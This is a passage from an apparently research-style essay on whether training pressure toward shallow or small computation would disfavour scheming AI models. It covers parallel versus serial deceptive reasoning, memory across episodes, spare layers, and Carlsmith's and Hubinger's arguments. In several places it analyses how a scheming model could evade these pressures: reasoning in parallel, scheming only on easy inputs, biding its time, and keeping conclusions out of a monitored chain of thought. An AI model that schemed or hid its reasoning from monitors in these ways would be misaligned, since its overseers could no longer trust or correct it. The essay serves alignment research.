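| Arrangement | Longest chain | Total work | Fits in 100 layers | Fits in 65 layers |
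|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 60 | 60 | yes | yes |
| Reasoning first, then the task | 70 | 70 | yes | no |
| Reasoning beside the task | 61 | 71 | yes | yes |

In a 100-layer network, all three arrangements fit and take the same time. A 65-layer network is too shallow to reason before doing the task, but it can still reason in parallel with the task if it is wide enough. A limit on depth therefore excludes only one of the two deceptive arrangements, and only when layers are scarce. In a 100-layer network, an implicit bias towards short chains would still penalise the extra 10 layers needed to reason first, but it would barely affect the parallel version.

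Carlsmith acknowledges that his estimate may not apply to models that can do the extra reasoning in parallel. How much they can do in parallel depends on the kind of reasoning. A network can prepare a cooperative answer while it checks whether it should cooperate, then use the result of the check at the end. The simple deceptive program can do less in parallel, because it can't pursue the rewarded goal until it has worked out what that goal is. Sabotage may also add serial steps, because a model can't hide a flaw in a piece of code before it has worked out at least part of the code. So a bias towards shorter serial computation would most disfavour active sabotage and programs that work out their goal afresh, and would least disfavour a model that cooperates while it waits for an opportunity.

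A penalty on total computation would count the extra reasoning that deception requires, whether it ran in series or in parallel. If training favoured small circuits, as Jacot's theorem about residual networks might suggest, that would be a more consistent obstacle to deception than a preference for low depth. But the penalty would count useful reasoning in the same way, so a deceptive model could still be favoured if its simpler goal saved more gates than its scheming used.

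Attention gives a language model a memory that saves work but does not shorten the serial computation behind each answer. At later tokens, the model can retrieve a conclusion it reached at an earlier token instead of computing it again. But if the conclusion took ten layers to compute, it is available to later tokens only from layer 11 upwards. To have the conclusion at the first layer, the model needs to store it in its weights or write it in its chain of thought, where a monitor might read it.

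*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* recommends avoiding memory that lasts from one training episode to the next. With such memory, a model can work out its strategy once and reuse it in every later episode, so the average time this takes per episode becomes negligible and a penalty on time has little effect. Memory reduces the serial depth needed in later episodes if they receive the conclusion as input, because the model can then start from it without repeating any of the steps.

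The number of spare layers also varies between inputs, from most of them on an easy problem to almost none on a problem that needs every layer. Experiments by Csordás and colleagues suggest that language models often have some slack in the second half of their layers, but nobody knows whether a model could use those layers for something else without making its predictions worse. If it could, a limit on depth might do little to hinder a model that schemed only on easy inputs.

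### Small differences and stronger pressure

Even when the extra reasoning reduces performance, the effect may be too small to influence training. Carlsmith writes that differences of 0.1% in computation or 0.0001% in parameters could easily be "in the noise" compared with how early training stops or how much scratch space the model gets.

The comparison of network designs by Wang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much extra depth helps. With hyper-connections, doubling the number of layers lowered the loss by 0.030. If each doubling helps equally, 0.1% more depth lowers the loss by about 0.00004. In the ordinary residual design, extra depth did not lower the loss. These figures are averages over ordinary text, and a task that needs long serial reasoning could benefit much more.

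A small disadvantage can still matter if it pushes the weights in the same direction at every step of a long training run. *Scheming AIs* mentions an informal estimate of more than a million updates for a trillion-parameter model. However, SGD can remove a schemer's extra reasoning only through a series of small changes that each lower the loss. If removing one part of the reasoning makes the model perform worse until an honest goal is in place, the schemer can persist even though an honest model would do slightly better. The same obstacle makes long computations hard to learn when their parts bring no benefit on their own.

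Developers could try to make the disadvantage larger. Carlsmith suggests giving models less time or computation, making them plan in text that people can read, and setting traps that take more thought to recognise. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* proposes limiting the model to a few serial steps per action, then slowly raising the limit until it performs well. A successful deceptive program has to solve the task and also do its extra reasoning, so the honest program should fit within the limit first.

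The increases have to be small for this to work. If the honest program needs 20 steps and the deceptive one needs 23, a limit raised one step at a time stops at 20 and excludes the deceptive program. A limit raised 8 steps at a time stops at 24, which allows both. If the deceptive program does its extra reasoning in parallel and needs only 21 steps, even increases of 2 from an odd starting point would allow it.

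Starting with a small network also does not ensure that the final one uses little depth, since depth-grown language models generally had higher depth scores than ordinary ones. However, those experiments kept adding layers up to a planned size, so they did not test the proposal to stop at the first depth that works.

Stricter limits also make models less capable, so developers have a strong incentive to relax them. Hubinger instead expects speed to matter less as models grow, because larger models have more computation available and can use simple algorithms that take longer to run. Part of his view rests on double descent, and Carlsmith mentions the reply that current large models don't fit all their training data, so they may not be in the range where double descent favours larger size. Hubinger's argument also treats size as a single quantity. Making a model wider gives it more room for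 parallel reasoning, while making it deeper allows longer chains of serial steps, so the same increase in parameters can relax either limit and leave the other in place.
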